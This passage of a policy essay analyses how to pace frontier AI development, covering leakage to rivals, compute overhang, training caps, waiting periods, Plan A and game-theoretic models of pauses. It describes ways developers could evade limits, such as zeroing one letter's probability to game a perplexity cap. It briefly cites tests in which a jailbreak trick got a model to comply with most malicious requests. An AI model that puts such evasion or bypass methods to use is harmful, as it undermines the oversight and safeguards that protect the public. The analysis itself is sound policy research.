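The follower in the top row may be too weak to represent China, since the model has its own research running only as fast as 1.7% of the leader's compute would allow. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The Chinese company's own research would then run at 53% of the American speed, which falls between the last two rows and implies a catch-up time of six to eight months. Something other than compute could be holding Chinese research back, but a year looks like an optimistic estimate of how long the United States could stop without losing its lead.

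A leader that slows down can keep its lead for longer than one that stops. In Gan's model, the follower never overtakes as long as the leader progresses at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. With the weak follower, the leader needs to use about 0.9% of its compute on capabilities, compared with 50% at full speed. If it uses 0.5%, the follower overtakes after about 20 months. With Parrack's ratio, the same formula gives about 14%. Even if the leader stays ahead, its lead shrinks while it moves slowly, which leaves less room for a later pause.

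Gan's follower is also a poor replacement for the leader once it is ahead, because it has nobody left to learn from. If the leader pauses for 36 months, the follower passes it after 12. But the leader resumes with much more compute and, less than four months later, is still the first to reach the model's final milestone, AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Leakage is therefore zero when measured by the arrival of that milestone, although the follower has the world's best AI for about two years.

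The two obvious ways to delay the follower's catching up are to slow its own research, for instance with chip controls, and to reduce diffusion with better security. Cutting the follower's research speed by a quarter lengthens the catch-up time from 12 to 13.5 months. Halving the rate of diffusion lengthens it to 14.9 months.

### Domestic rules that raise global risk

A slowdown can reduce the danger from one country's AI and still make the world less safe. In Gan's model, each country's AI has its own monthly risk of catastrophe, which rises with capability and the speed of progress and falls as safety research accumulates. Gan assumes that the follower gains safety knowledge half as fast as the leader does at full speed.

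In this model, two rules raise the total risk of catastrophe when a follower is racing behind the leader. One is a ceiling on monthly risk, which forces the leader to slow down whenever its AI becomes too dangerous. The other is a research lag, a waiting period before developers can use a new model for AI research. Without a follower, the ceiling would lower the leader's risk of catastrophe from 75% to 65%, and the lag would lower it to 68%.

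| Leader's policy | Global risk if the danger ends when one country finishes | Global risk if both countries continue to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Research lag | 87% | 97% |
| 5% of compute on capabilities, 25% on safety | 41% | 86% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 94% |

The ceiling and the lag slow the leader mainly in the late stages, when AI is most capable. This gives the follower time to narrow the gap and add risk of its own. The follower contributes 13 percentage points of the global risk at full speed, 47 under the ceiling and 36 under the lag. A constant limit on research compute spreads the delay more evenly and does better.

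This result depends on what happens after the first country reaches the final milestone. The middle column assumes that its arrival ends the danger from both countries, for example because it can use its AI to stop the other. Delaying the leader is then harmful because it also delays the end of that danger. The last column assumes that the follower continues regardless, and neither rule then raises global risk. But a pause by the leader alone also loses most of its benefit, unless the leader's safety research spreads. If the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress, the 94% falls to 47%.

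All of these percentages depend on assumed inputs. The 75% starting risk and the 18 months that full-speed development takes in the model come from an AI Futures Project example, and Gan describes the model's numbers as a scenario, not estimates. They support only the limited conclusion that a rule which looks good for one country on its own can backfire when a less careful rival is close behind. They don't justify ranking real policies, and the research lag in particular could do better against a follower that is further behind.

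### The case against slowing down alone

When a leader in AI slows down, who makes up the lost progress may matter as much as how much they make up. The developer that takes the lead can be less careful than the one that stopped, just as the oil that fills a gap in supply can be dirtier than the oil it replaces. In Astral Codex Ten's version of the argument, the companies that care most about safety are the most likely to obey a pause, so a badly enforced pause mainly hurts them.

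The leakage argument is most convincing against voluntary pauses by single companies. If a careful company stops for six months and a careless one passes it after two months, the careless company has the world's best models for the remaining four. A law that binds every American company solves the problem within the United States but not between countries.

Amodei's September essay concludes that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his reasoning. Amodei thinks a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" because Chinese projects would risk losing control of their AI, which American companies are trying to prevent. If those projects avoided that risk, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

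Anthropic makes the case in more detail in its policy paper. It argues that authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that AI could remove that limit. If a Chinese company had built a model like Claude Mythos first, the Chinese government would have had first use of a tool for breaking into American infrastructure. Anthropic also argues that Chinese companies are less careful. Only three of 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

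Anthropic competes with these companies and would gain from tighter limits on them, which is a reason for some caution about its forecasts. The government's test results are harder to dismiss, but they concern misuse. They are weaker evidence about which country would be more likely to lose control of a much more capable system.

Even a slowdown that stays within the American lead has critics. A few days after Amodei proposed one, Leavy (2026) attacked the proposal in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

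### The case for slowing down anyway

The AI Futures Project thinks a slowdown in the United States alone would still help. Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. China might choose to slow down too, since it also wants AI to be safe. If it did not, the United States could speed up again before losing its lead, and what it had learned about enforcing limits would be useful in a later agreement.

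The security argument is probably the best of these. American companies cannot yet protect their models from a determined government, so if they race to build superhuman AI, China may steal it soon afterwards. A country that slows down and uses the time to improve security could end up with a larger lead in superhuman AI, where a lead matters most. A slowdown without that security work would leave the models just as easy to steal.

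Parrack argues that America's lead of a few months over China matters less than its roughly nine-to-one advantage in compute. Even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many of them for research, business or defence. American companies could use part of their compute to match the speed of Chinese research and the rest for safety. They might not lose much time, because OpenAI has already lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release.

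Losing the lead therefore need not mean permanent defeat, as some fear, but this depends on the compute advantage lasting through the slowdown. The nine-to-one ratio also compares whole countries. If China pooled its chips in one project while American companies kept theirs separate, the advantage at the frontier would be much smaller.

Others question how much a lead matters. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. If AI spreads that fast, a country that gives up safety rules for speed gains only a brief advantage. Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small lead in models would lead to military domination when drones also need factories, minerals and trained engineers. A very large lead could also be dangerous. Bauschard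 cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that China might move against Taiwan or sabotage American AI projects if it thought the United States was about to gain a lasting advantage.

Amodei and the AI Futures Project both accept that the United States can use its lead to slow down, and both want to prevent China from overtaking. They disagree mainly about whether the lead provides enough time. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, but Lifland expects that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than any estimate of the American lead. Lifland would therefore use a pause to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume development, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

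## Does a limit on training push progress into other methods or store it up for later?

Even if no rival is involved, a developer can make up much of the progress it loses to a limit. If a government caps its largest training runs, the developer can put the same chips, staff and money into other ways of improving its models. It can also save some of what it can't use under the cap for when the cap ends.

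### Ways around a cap on large runs

A cap that applies only to pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, does not restrict the post-training that follows, which can add a great deal of capability. Post-training consists largely of reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers and teaches it to write code or solve science problems. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 predicted unseen text about equally well after pretraining, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had a score of 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

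Models such as o3 do more computation before they answer, and a limit on training does not restrict this either. The extra computation is expensive when millions of customers are asking questions, but a company might pay a hundred times the usual price for an answer that improves its next model. The extra computation therefore probably matters more for the company's own research than for its products.

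Better algorithms are probably the largest loophole. *My picture of the present in AI* puts their share of overall AI progress at perhaps 60–80%, with the rest coming from larger training runs and more spending on data. If a cap stopped everything except algorithmic progress, capabilities would still advance at 60–80% of their old speed, so a year under the cap would set a developer back only 2.4 to 4.8 months. The setback could be smaller if the developer moved staff and chips from the cancelled runs to research on algorithms. It could be larger if many new methods help only in big runs, or if researchers need big runs to test them.

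If the rule counts training runs separately, a developer can also keep each run just below the limit. It could train a model with 90% of the allowed operations, then later train the same model with as many again. A rule that counts all the operations that went into a model prevents this. The rule also has to cover the operations that went into a larger, older model if the developer uses that model's answers to train a smaller one.

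### What 10^26 operations can buy

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, used that number as the threshold for requiring developers to report their training runs. Anthropic has clarified that its compute figure includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

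A cap of 10^26 operations would therefore have allowed most of the Claude models of 2026, though perhaps not the strongest. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more even if most models did not. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations, and that methods developed since then would let Anthropic match it with a third as many. If so, a cap slightly above 10^26 would have blocked the original model but allowed an equally capable one within about a year.

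The cap would have to keep falling to stay equally strict. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of six each year, as in the earlier example of a hurried training run, a cap that starts at 10^26 would have to drop to about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two.

Kaplan nevertheless says compute may be the most important resource for AI research. This is consistent with the small training runs, because companies also need compute for the many experiments that lead to better methods. A cap on individual runs would not restrict those experiments. Larsen and Dean propose limiting the share of its compute that a company spends on capabilities, which would restrict them too.

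### Limiting prediction instead of operations

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a limit that would also cover improvements in pretraining algorithms. Companies would agree not to train models below a certain pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specified milestone. A better algorithm would not help a company get around this limit, because it lowers the loss just as extra compute does.

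Companies could still get around a limit on pre-training through post-training. Lorica reports Anthropic's concerns that companies would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and that they could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) write that existing pretrained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build smarter AI despite the limit.

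They also show how a company could cheat. Perplexity, another way of expressing the loss, is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between when it predicts the next piece of text. A model that gives zero probability to the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text that contains one. It would therefore pass any limit on how low perplexity can go, even though it could be extremely capable without using the letter. An auditor would easily spot this trick, but there are probably subtler ones.

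Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, though they prefer other forms of pacing. They argue that a limit with gaps would set a standard that companies could later extend to post-training. That seems reasonable as long as nobody treats the first version as sufficient.

### Why a six-week delay costs only a few days

Using the AI Futures Project's modelling, Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay sets dangerous capabilities back by a median of only two to three days. In this estimate, Anthropic's other research, rather than competitors' work, makes up the remaining 93% to 95% of the delay. Its researchers can keep improving algorithms and post-training existing models, so the run that starts in January should benefit from better methods than one that started in November.

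In a discussion under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one commenter doubted that the delay was a sacrifice and asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have moved its compute to post-training anyway. Another replied that if the company were using the announcement as cover for racing ahead, someone would expose it. Amodei's stated purpose was mainly to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy the model. Six weeks could help with both even if frontier AI development hardly slows.

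A waiting period instead restricts the use of a new model for AI research. Anthropic is trying 14 days, and Amodei suggested that the law should start at 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimated the effect on two milestones. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's takeoff model to estimate the effect on a third milestone, superintelligence.

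| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

For these figures, Lifland assumed that the wait applies throughout the takeoff, the period in which AI increasingly automates its own development. For the longer wait, he also assumed that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous. His estimates are medians of wide ranges.

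The delays are modest because researchers keep using the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly behind the new one. The delays grow at later milestones because a two-month-old model is much further behind when progress is fast. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an 18-month takeoff. By a rough calculation from its formulas, a company that had to use a three-month-old model would do research about 12% more slowly six months into the takeoff, and at about a third of full speed at the end.

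Very long waits bring diminishing returns. In Gan's scenario, the wait has to last 21 months to delay any milestone by a year, because the company's growing compute speeds up research even with an old model.

The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks a 14-day wait is hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off. Even if all research stopped during each wait, six waits would add up to only 12 weeks. The modelling is consistent with his view of the size of the effect, although a company that has practised a short wait may find a longer one easier to adopt.

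### The overhang argument

Compute overhang is compute that builds up while a limit restricts its use for training, and that developers can use at once when the limit ends. The risk of an overhang was a common objection to the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 open letter. Opponents argued that chips would keep getting better and more plentiful during a pause, so companies could train much larger models as soon as it ended. Capabilities would then jump instead of rising in steps that researchers could study.

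Companies that could not train with their chips could still use them to serve customers, which weakens the argument that they would buy fewer. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that demand for model output appears to be growing much faster than the supply of computing. It also estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, so a pause at those companies would not stop most other buyers from ordering chips.

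The same demand makes a sudden jump after a pause more expensive, because a company would have to take chips away from paying customers to catch up. It might still do so if it expected the next model to earn more.

Another reply, from Larsen and colleagues, is that an overhang makes a slowdown harmful only if the harm from faster progress afterwards outweighs the benefit of the extra time beforehand. They add that governments could lift the limit gradually, or keep it.

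### Starting a year late with an eighth of the compute

Gan's model shows what a developer could do with compute that grows during a pause. In its main scenario, the developer's compute doubles every six months, and at full speed half of it goes to capabilities research. Suppose the company has 100 units of compute at the start and uses 50 of them for this research. If it waits a year, it has 400 units, and the same 50 units are only an eighth of the total. In general,

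share needed after a delay = original share / growth in compute during the delay,

which here is 50% / 4 = 12.5%.

This share stays the same for the whole takeoff. Eighteen months into the original plan, the company would have had 800 units and used 400 for research. On the late schedule, it reaches that stage in month 30, when it has 3,200 units, so the 400 used for research are again an eighth of the total. Gan calls this a replay because the company reaches every milestone in the original plan exactly 12 months late.

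Fourfold annual growth is a little faster than the recent growth in the capacity of the largest data centres. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, a company that started a year late would need 15% of its compute instead of 12.5%.

The company has 37.5% of its compute to spare compared with its original plan, and it could use this for safety research. In the most cautious version, it spends the first year entirely on safety, then divides its compute between the replay and more safety work, leaving none for customers until month 30. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 2%. Customers lose 13% of the value of the services they would have received over five years, including all the value from the first two years.

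A version with smaller losses for customers spends 7.5 months on safety before the replay. After that, 21% of compute goes to capabilities, 40% to safety and 39% to customers. Customers lose 4.1% of five-year value, but the probability of catastrophe is 8%.

These percentages depend on an assumption about how useful safety research is. Gan chose it to match the AI Futures Project's judgments, and it implies that a month of safety research at the usual level removes 8.3% of all later risk. If the research is only 69% as productive, the most cautious version leaves an 8% risk instead of 2%. That version would also do much worse if what researchers learned from early models did not apply to later ones. The one-eighth share does not depend on any of this.

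Nothing in the growth of compute makes the company use the spare part for safety. It could return to spending half of its compute on capabilities and catch up faster. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of compute, so it doubles each year while compute quadruples. The total research needed to reach the final milestone, AI that surpasses human experts in every field, is proportional to 2^1.5 − 1 = 1.83 at full speed, where 1.5 is the length of the takeoff in years. After a one-year pause, the company reaches the same total at time T, where

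2^T − 2^1 = 1.83,

so T is 1.94 years, or about 23 months. A 12-month pause has delayed the final milestone by only five months. The same formula gives the result for other shares.

| Share of compute spent on capabilities after a 12-month pause | Final milestone reached in month | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 30.0 | 12.0 months |
| 25% | 26.4 | 8.4 months |
| 50% | 23.2 | 5.2 months |
| 100% | 20.6 | 2.6 months |

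In this model, an overhang can make up most of the delay caused by a pause, but even a company that devotes all its compute to catching up finishes later than it would have without the pause. The overhang does speed up the last part of development. A company that devotes 50% of its compute to catching up gets through 18 months' worth of development in about 11 months.

Whether that speed is dangerous depends on where the risk comes from. Gan distinguishes between the risk of having a dangerous model in use, which grows with time, and the risk of moving to a stronger model, which depends on how far capabilities advance. Catching up quickly reduces the first risk, because the company spends less time at each level, but doesn't change the second. A year-long pause at the start therefore lowers the probability of catastrophe by almost five percentage points, even if safety research achieves nothing.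 A year-long pause that starts at month 12.8 or later raises the risk, because the company already has a dangerous model in use while it waits.

People who worry about overhang would reject the assumption that it doesn't matter how fast a company moves to a stronger model. If researchers need months with each model to notice what is wrong with it, making the move in 11 months could be much more dangerous than making it in 18. Gan acknowledges that faster catch-up could add risk in that case. The main disagreement seems to be over how much this speed affects risk, which nobody has measured.

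### Which limits are most exposed

A limit can also store up more than compute. Larsen and colleagues point out that under a cap on pretraining, companies may keep discovering algorithms they are not yet allowed to use. Under a waiting period, they build up finished models.

| Limit | How a developer can make up progress | What it can store |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on operations in a training run | Better algorithms, smaller runs, more computation per answer; also post-training if the cap omits it | Compute, and methods that need larger runs |
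| Threshold based on pretraining loss | Post-training, more computation per answer | Unused pretraining algorithms, compute |
| Threshold based on overall capability | Very little, unless it hides what its models can do | Algorithms, compute |
| Waiting period before research use | Research with the previous model | Finished models |
| Limit on the share of compute for capabilities | More efficient research, or labelling capabilities work as something else | Compute |

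Compute caps leave the most room for progress through other methods, because they restrict only one input to progress. A threshold for overall capability leaves the least room, since it counts an improvement whatever method produced it. But it may lead to the largest jump when it ends, because a company that has reached the threshold can keep improving its methods and buying chips. Reducing one problem can therefore make the other worse. According to Larsen and colleagues, a limit on pretraining loss creates somewhat less overhang than a cap on general capabilities, because it lets companies use some of their progress through post-training.

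Stored algorithms are harder to control than stored chips. They can leak or be stolen, which would speed up other developers even while the limit was in force. Stored compute is easier to see, but a company can redirect it quickly. Suppose a limit cuts the share of compute that a company spends on capabilities from two-thirds to a fifth. Under Gan's square-root rule, research slows to 55% of its former speed. When the limit ends, research almost immediately becomes about 1.8 times as fast as during the limit, even without any growth in compute.

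A waiting period limits how much unused progress can build up, because each model becomes available for research when its wait ends. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes letting the company continue training a model while it waits, since stopping the training would cause unused algorithms to accumulate as well. A company might try to avoid the wait by improving its models in steps too small to count as new. Under annawang's proposal, a model would have to wait if it was substantially better than the last one to complete its wait, so small steps would eventually add up to a model that the rule covers.

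## Could an AI limit be designed to prevent hurry and replacement?

A government can remove much of the reason to hurry by choosing carefully when a limit starts and which models it exempts. Replacement is harder to prevent because it depends on developers the government may not control.

### Removing the reasons to hurry

The simplest remedy is to give no notice. As with oil, a government could freeze development at its present level and work out better rules afterwards. The AI Futures Project suggests this sequence for the United States. At first, companies would have to use all their compute to serve outside customers, so they could not train frontier models. Later rules might let them use 70% of it for customers, 25% for safety research that they publish, and 5% for capabilities.

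The group thinks the government could start a simple freeze with almost no preparation. But such a freeze would also stop companies from using their chips for safety research, because regulators would struggle to tell that research apart from capabilities research. Starting the freeze without warning would be hard, too. Agencies take too long to write rules, so Congress would probably have to pass a law, and the debate would give developers advance notice.

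If developers get some warning anyway, the government can exempt only models that were already in use when it announced the limit. A model finished in a hurry after the announcement would then stop earning money on the day the limit started, so companies would rarely profit from hurrying. Companies that were partway through a training run at the time of the announcement would bear the cost. The government could compensate them for what they had spent before the announcement, but covering later spending would bring back the incentive to hurry.

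Another option is to replace the date with a capability threshold. A company that hurries before a deadline is further ahead when it has to stop, whereas with a threshold it has to stop at the same level however fast it gets there. Companies might still race to reach the threshold first, but announcing the limit would give them little new reason to do so.

The AI Futures Project would ideally limit risk instead of capability. Outside assessors would estimate the chance that a company's AI causes an existential catastrophe, and the government might require companies to keep it below 1% a month. The project admits that companies might struggle to achieve even this, and that 1% is enormous by the standards of aviation, where US regulators allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Such estimates are also subjective. Companies would press assessors for lower numbers,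 and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. Both would be harder to do under a rule about compute.

### Keeping others from filling the gap

Leakage from an oil treaty depends heavily on the members' share of world production, but leakage from an AI agreement depends more on how far behind the nearest outsider is. Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Yet *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that an American halt might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If China stopped too, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

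The formula for AI leakage implies that a two-year pause by both countries would then not leak, but a ten-year pause would leak 80%. A long halt therefore needs nearly every country that could build frontier AI to take part. Each new member may want a say in the rules, which makes them harder to agree on and change.

Governments can also slow outsiders down. They can limit an outsider's own research by controlling the few companies that make advanced AI chips or the machines used to produce them, and limit what it learns from the leader by improving security. In Gan's main scenario, an outsider needs 12 months to catch up with a halted leader, and a 10% cut in either its own research speed or its rate of learning from the leader adds about 0.6 months to that time.

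Chip controls matter more against a stronger rival. Suppose the follower is still six months behind but gets only 41% of its progress from the leader. By Gan's formula, a 10% cut in the follower's research speed still adds about 0.6 months to its lag, whereas a 10% cut in its learning from the leader adds less than 0.2. But chip controls reduce manufacturers' sales, and buyers who expect the controls will stockpile chips. Security also has a drawback, because researchers who keep their methods secret cannot easily check one another's work.

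A government can also make its restraint depend on what others do. The AI Futures Project suggests that the United States start with a risk limit it could meet alone while staying ahead of China. The government would then tighten the limit if China adopted similar rules and relax it if China sped up. This protects the leader from losing too much, but the American government would have to know how fast Chinese developers were moving. Speeding up in response would also increase the danger to the United States.

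### The November 2025 proposal

The agreement that MIRI's researchers proposed in November 2025 would ban new training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The 10^24 cap is very strict, since training DeepSeek's R1 model took about 4 × 10^24 operations.

But if better algorithms keep cutting the compute needed sixfold a year, developers could train a model as good as R1 within the cap after about nine months. The proposal therefore also bans research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Governments would enforce the ban partly by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers.

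The United States and China would lead the coalition and initially make up its executive council. They would offer other countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Countries that refused to join could face sanctions, and the coalition would disrupt attempts to build superintelligence if necessary. This design addresses the leakage objection more fully than most, but it risks conflict with a country that insists on continuing.

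Existing chips would move into monitored facilities. Outside these facilities, the coalition would prohibit anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips together, a set that cost about $500,000 in 2025. Companies could use the monitored chips to run existing models. The agreement would control existing computing power without destroying it, so developers could use the chips for training again if the agreement collapsed.

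### Plan A

Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, would let AI keep improving under supervision for much of the delay it proposes. The project's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation rather than a prediction, through a scenario in which governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Gan, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and later pause for five years from 2035, once AI matches top human experts.

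Under the plan described in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, both countries declare their computing infrastructure, and the whole world temporarily stops training new models. After long negotiations, companies resume under "total research transparency", which requires them to publish their algorithms but not their model weights. If rivals can copy a better algorithm at once, a company has less to gain from finding one. Other countries can also see dangerous research and object to it.

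Publishing algorithms also helps secret projects. In *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a member of the team behind the plan roughly estimates that these projects could use about 38% of companies' progress under total transparency, 24% if only selected auditors and researchers could see the algorithms, and 7% under the strictest secrecy. But secrecy would also keep information from the wider world, which would get 90% of what matters for safety decisions under total transparency, 40% under selected access, and none under the strictest secrecy.

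Plan A reduces the leak by getting more of its progress from added compute, since governments can guard chips more easily than ideas. It also keeps frontier model weights secret. In the scenario, the step from AI that surpasses top human experts to superintelligence takes two months by default, so a secret project with a stolen model might need very little time to reach superintelligence.

This approach deliberately creates the overhang problem. The plan's supporters and critics call the accumulated compute "dry tinder", because it would make AI progress much faster if the deal broke down. The proposed safeguard is "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, close to China, and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal ended, each country would destroy its chips rather than let the other seize them, and both would go back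 to a smaller agreed reserve.

Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, compares this to halting a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with flammable buildings. He warns that a country that broke the deal could adopt all the banned software techniques almost immediately. The number of companies and countries able to do so would also grow during the 2030s. This seems a serious weakness because the plan depends on governments destroying some of their most valuable property during a crisis.

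In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, one participant preferred the opposite approach of heavily restricting the supply of chips and letting algorithms improve. The participant guessed that this could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. It would leave much less compute to misuse if the agreement failed, but better algorithms would gradually make the remaining chips more dangerous.

### How long can a pause between rivals last?

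Gan uses a game to ask when two countries would both choose to keep an agreement. A leader and a follower plan to pause capabilities research for 36 months, and either can secretly resume. Each country values the possible outcomes as follows:

- 3.2 if it advances secretly and the other does not respond in time
- 2.5 if both pause
- 1.0 if both race
- 0.6 if it waits while the other gets ahead

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, no matter what the other does. Both therefore advance and each gets a payoff of 1.0, although each would get 2.5 if both paused.

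Monitoring makes cheating less attractive. If a country discovers in time that the other is cheating, it resumes development, and the cheater gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. If p is the chance of discovery in time, cheating does not pay as long as

3.2 × (1 − p) + 1.0 × p ≤ 2.5,

which means that p must be at least 32%.

At the start, the follower would need 12 months to overtake the paused leader, so the leader has 12 months to discover the cheating. The monitoring needed for a 32% chance of discovery in that time costs each country 0.86, which both accept because pausing instead of racing is worth 1.5 to each. Cooperation remains possible as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs neither country more than it gains from cooperating.

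That condition gets harder to meet because compute keeps growing during the pause. The gap in capability stays the same, but a follower that starts cheating later has more chips to close it with. In the simplest case, where the follower learns nothing from the leader, it needs 6.0 months to catch up if it starts cheating when the pause begins, 3.3 months if it starts after one year and 1.7 months if it starts after two. The follower in Gan's main case relies heavily on learning from the leader, which extra chips do not speed up, so its catch-up time falls more slowly.

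With less time to discover cheating, countries need more intensive monitoring.

| Month of the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Cost of monitoring | Gain left after monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The gain runs out after 18.9 months. Gan then changes one condition at a time:

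- If both countries do the same safety research and verify it, cooperation lasts 25.5 months. Pausing becomes safer and therefore more valuable, so cheating is less tempting and countries will pay more for monitoring.
- If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts at least 31.8 months. The game ends there because the leader would resume on schedule before a cheating follower could overtake.
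- If a country needs two months to restart development after discovering cheating, cooperation lasts only 10.9 months.
- If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never reach an agreement.

Gan chose the values of the outcomes and the cost of monitoring without evidence, so these figures are not forecasts. Gan also treats being overtaken as decisive, although a leader that waited the full 36 months would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human experts. If all that mattered was reaching that milestone first, the follower would have much less reason to cheat.

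Other assumptions may be too favourable to an agreement. Parrack's estimate of American and Chinese compute implies that the follower's own research is much faster than in Gan's main scenario. If so, an agreement with the same monitoring cost could last at most two and a half months, and might never start.

The game also covers only whether cheating is tempting, not whether it would succeed. With the cheapest monitoring that deters cheating, a country that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of escaping discovery in time. To reduce that chance to 10% at the start of the pause, each country would have to spend about 5.2 on monitoring, more than three times what it gains from cooperating. Deterrence alone may not satisfy governments that fear an irrational or reckless rival.

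The five-year pause in Plan A is much longer than any period of cooperation in Gan's model. But countries in that model can respond to cheating only by racing, whereas Plan A would have countries respond by destroying compute. If they followed through, the cheater would lose many of the chips that make late cheating so fast.

### When would developers or countries stop on their own?

Fudenberg and Koh ask when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention. Disaster would permanently end both companies' profits, so each has a selfish reason to avoid it. The result depends on how likely disaster is:

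- At low risk, the companies race.
- At intermediate risk, they may race or pace, depending on what each expects the other to do.
- At high risk, only pacing is stable. A company in the lead would rather stop until its rival or safety research catches up.

Suppose profits grow by 4% a month when both companies race, and safety advances half as fast as capabilities do in a race. If both companies slow down to the speed of safety, profits grow by 2% a month with no risk of disaster. If capabilities and safety start level, racing is less profitable than slowing down when it adds a risk of disaster of more than 2% a month. Faster progress in safety lowers this threshold, because the companies give up less growth by waiting for it.

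The model makes pacing easier in two ways. In its main version, neither company can hide its progress from the other. Safety also advances at a fixed speed whatever the companies do. In reality, a company that earned less might spend less on safety research, or might need stronger models to do it well. But the companies in the model also ignore the harm a disaster would do to everyone else. Executives who cared about that harm would stop at a lower risk.

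*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to two states that can race towards superintelligence or pause. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Neither state will stop racing if the harm from losing control is small enough, but each prefers to pause, whatever the other does, if the harm is large enough. Between those extremes, both may want to pause but not trust each other, or the leader may pause while the state behind keeps racing.

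A rough calculation shows why the cost matters so much. Suppose a state that races is certain to win if it avoids catastrophe, the win is worth 1, and pausing is worth nothing. If catastrophe costs C, racing pays

0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × C,

which is negative once C exceeds about 5.7. If the risk were 5% instead of 15%, C would have to exceed 19. Roussel and colleagues base their 15% on surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of disasters on this scale. That does not establish 15% as the average estimate, let alone the true risk, and governments will act on their own estimates in any case.

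In their model, a pause is also easier when winning brings a smaller advantage or when states are unsure whether superintelligence is possible. States with nearly equal capabilities are the most likely to race. Near-equality is a problem in Gan's game too, but there because a close rival needs less time to get ahead secretly.

Gan also finds that fear of catastrophe does not always help an agreement. If racing carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, as in Gan's full scenario, the leader would rather keep waiting than answer cheating with a race. The follower knows this, so it has no reason to fear being caught. Safety research makes the leader's threat to resume believable after 6.1 months, and cooperation is then possible only until month 10.4. This problem does not arise in Roussel and colleagues' work when states fear catastrophe so much that they would not race even if they could get away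 with it. A slightly less fearful government might still be willing to cheat but unwilling to retaliate.

### The case against an agreement

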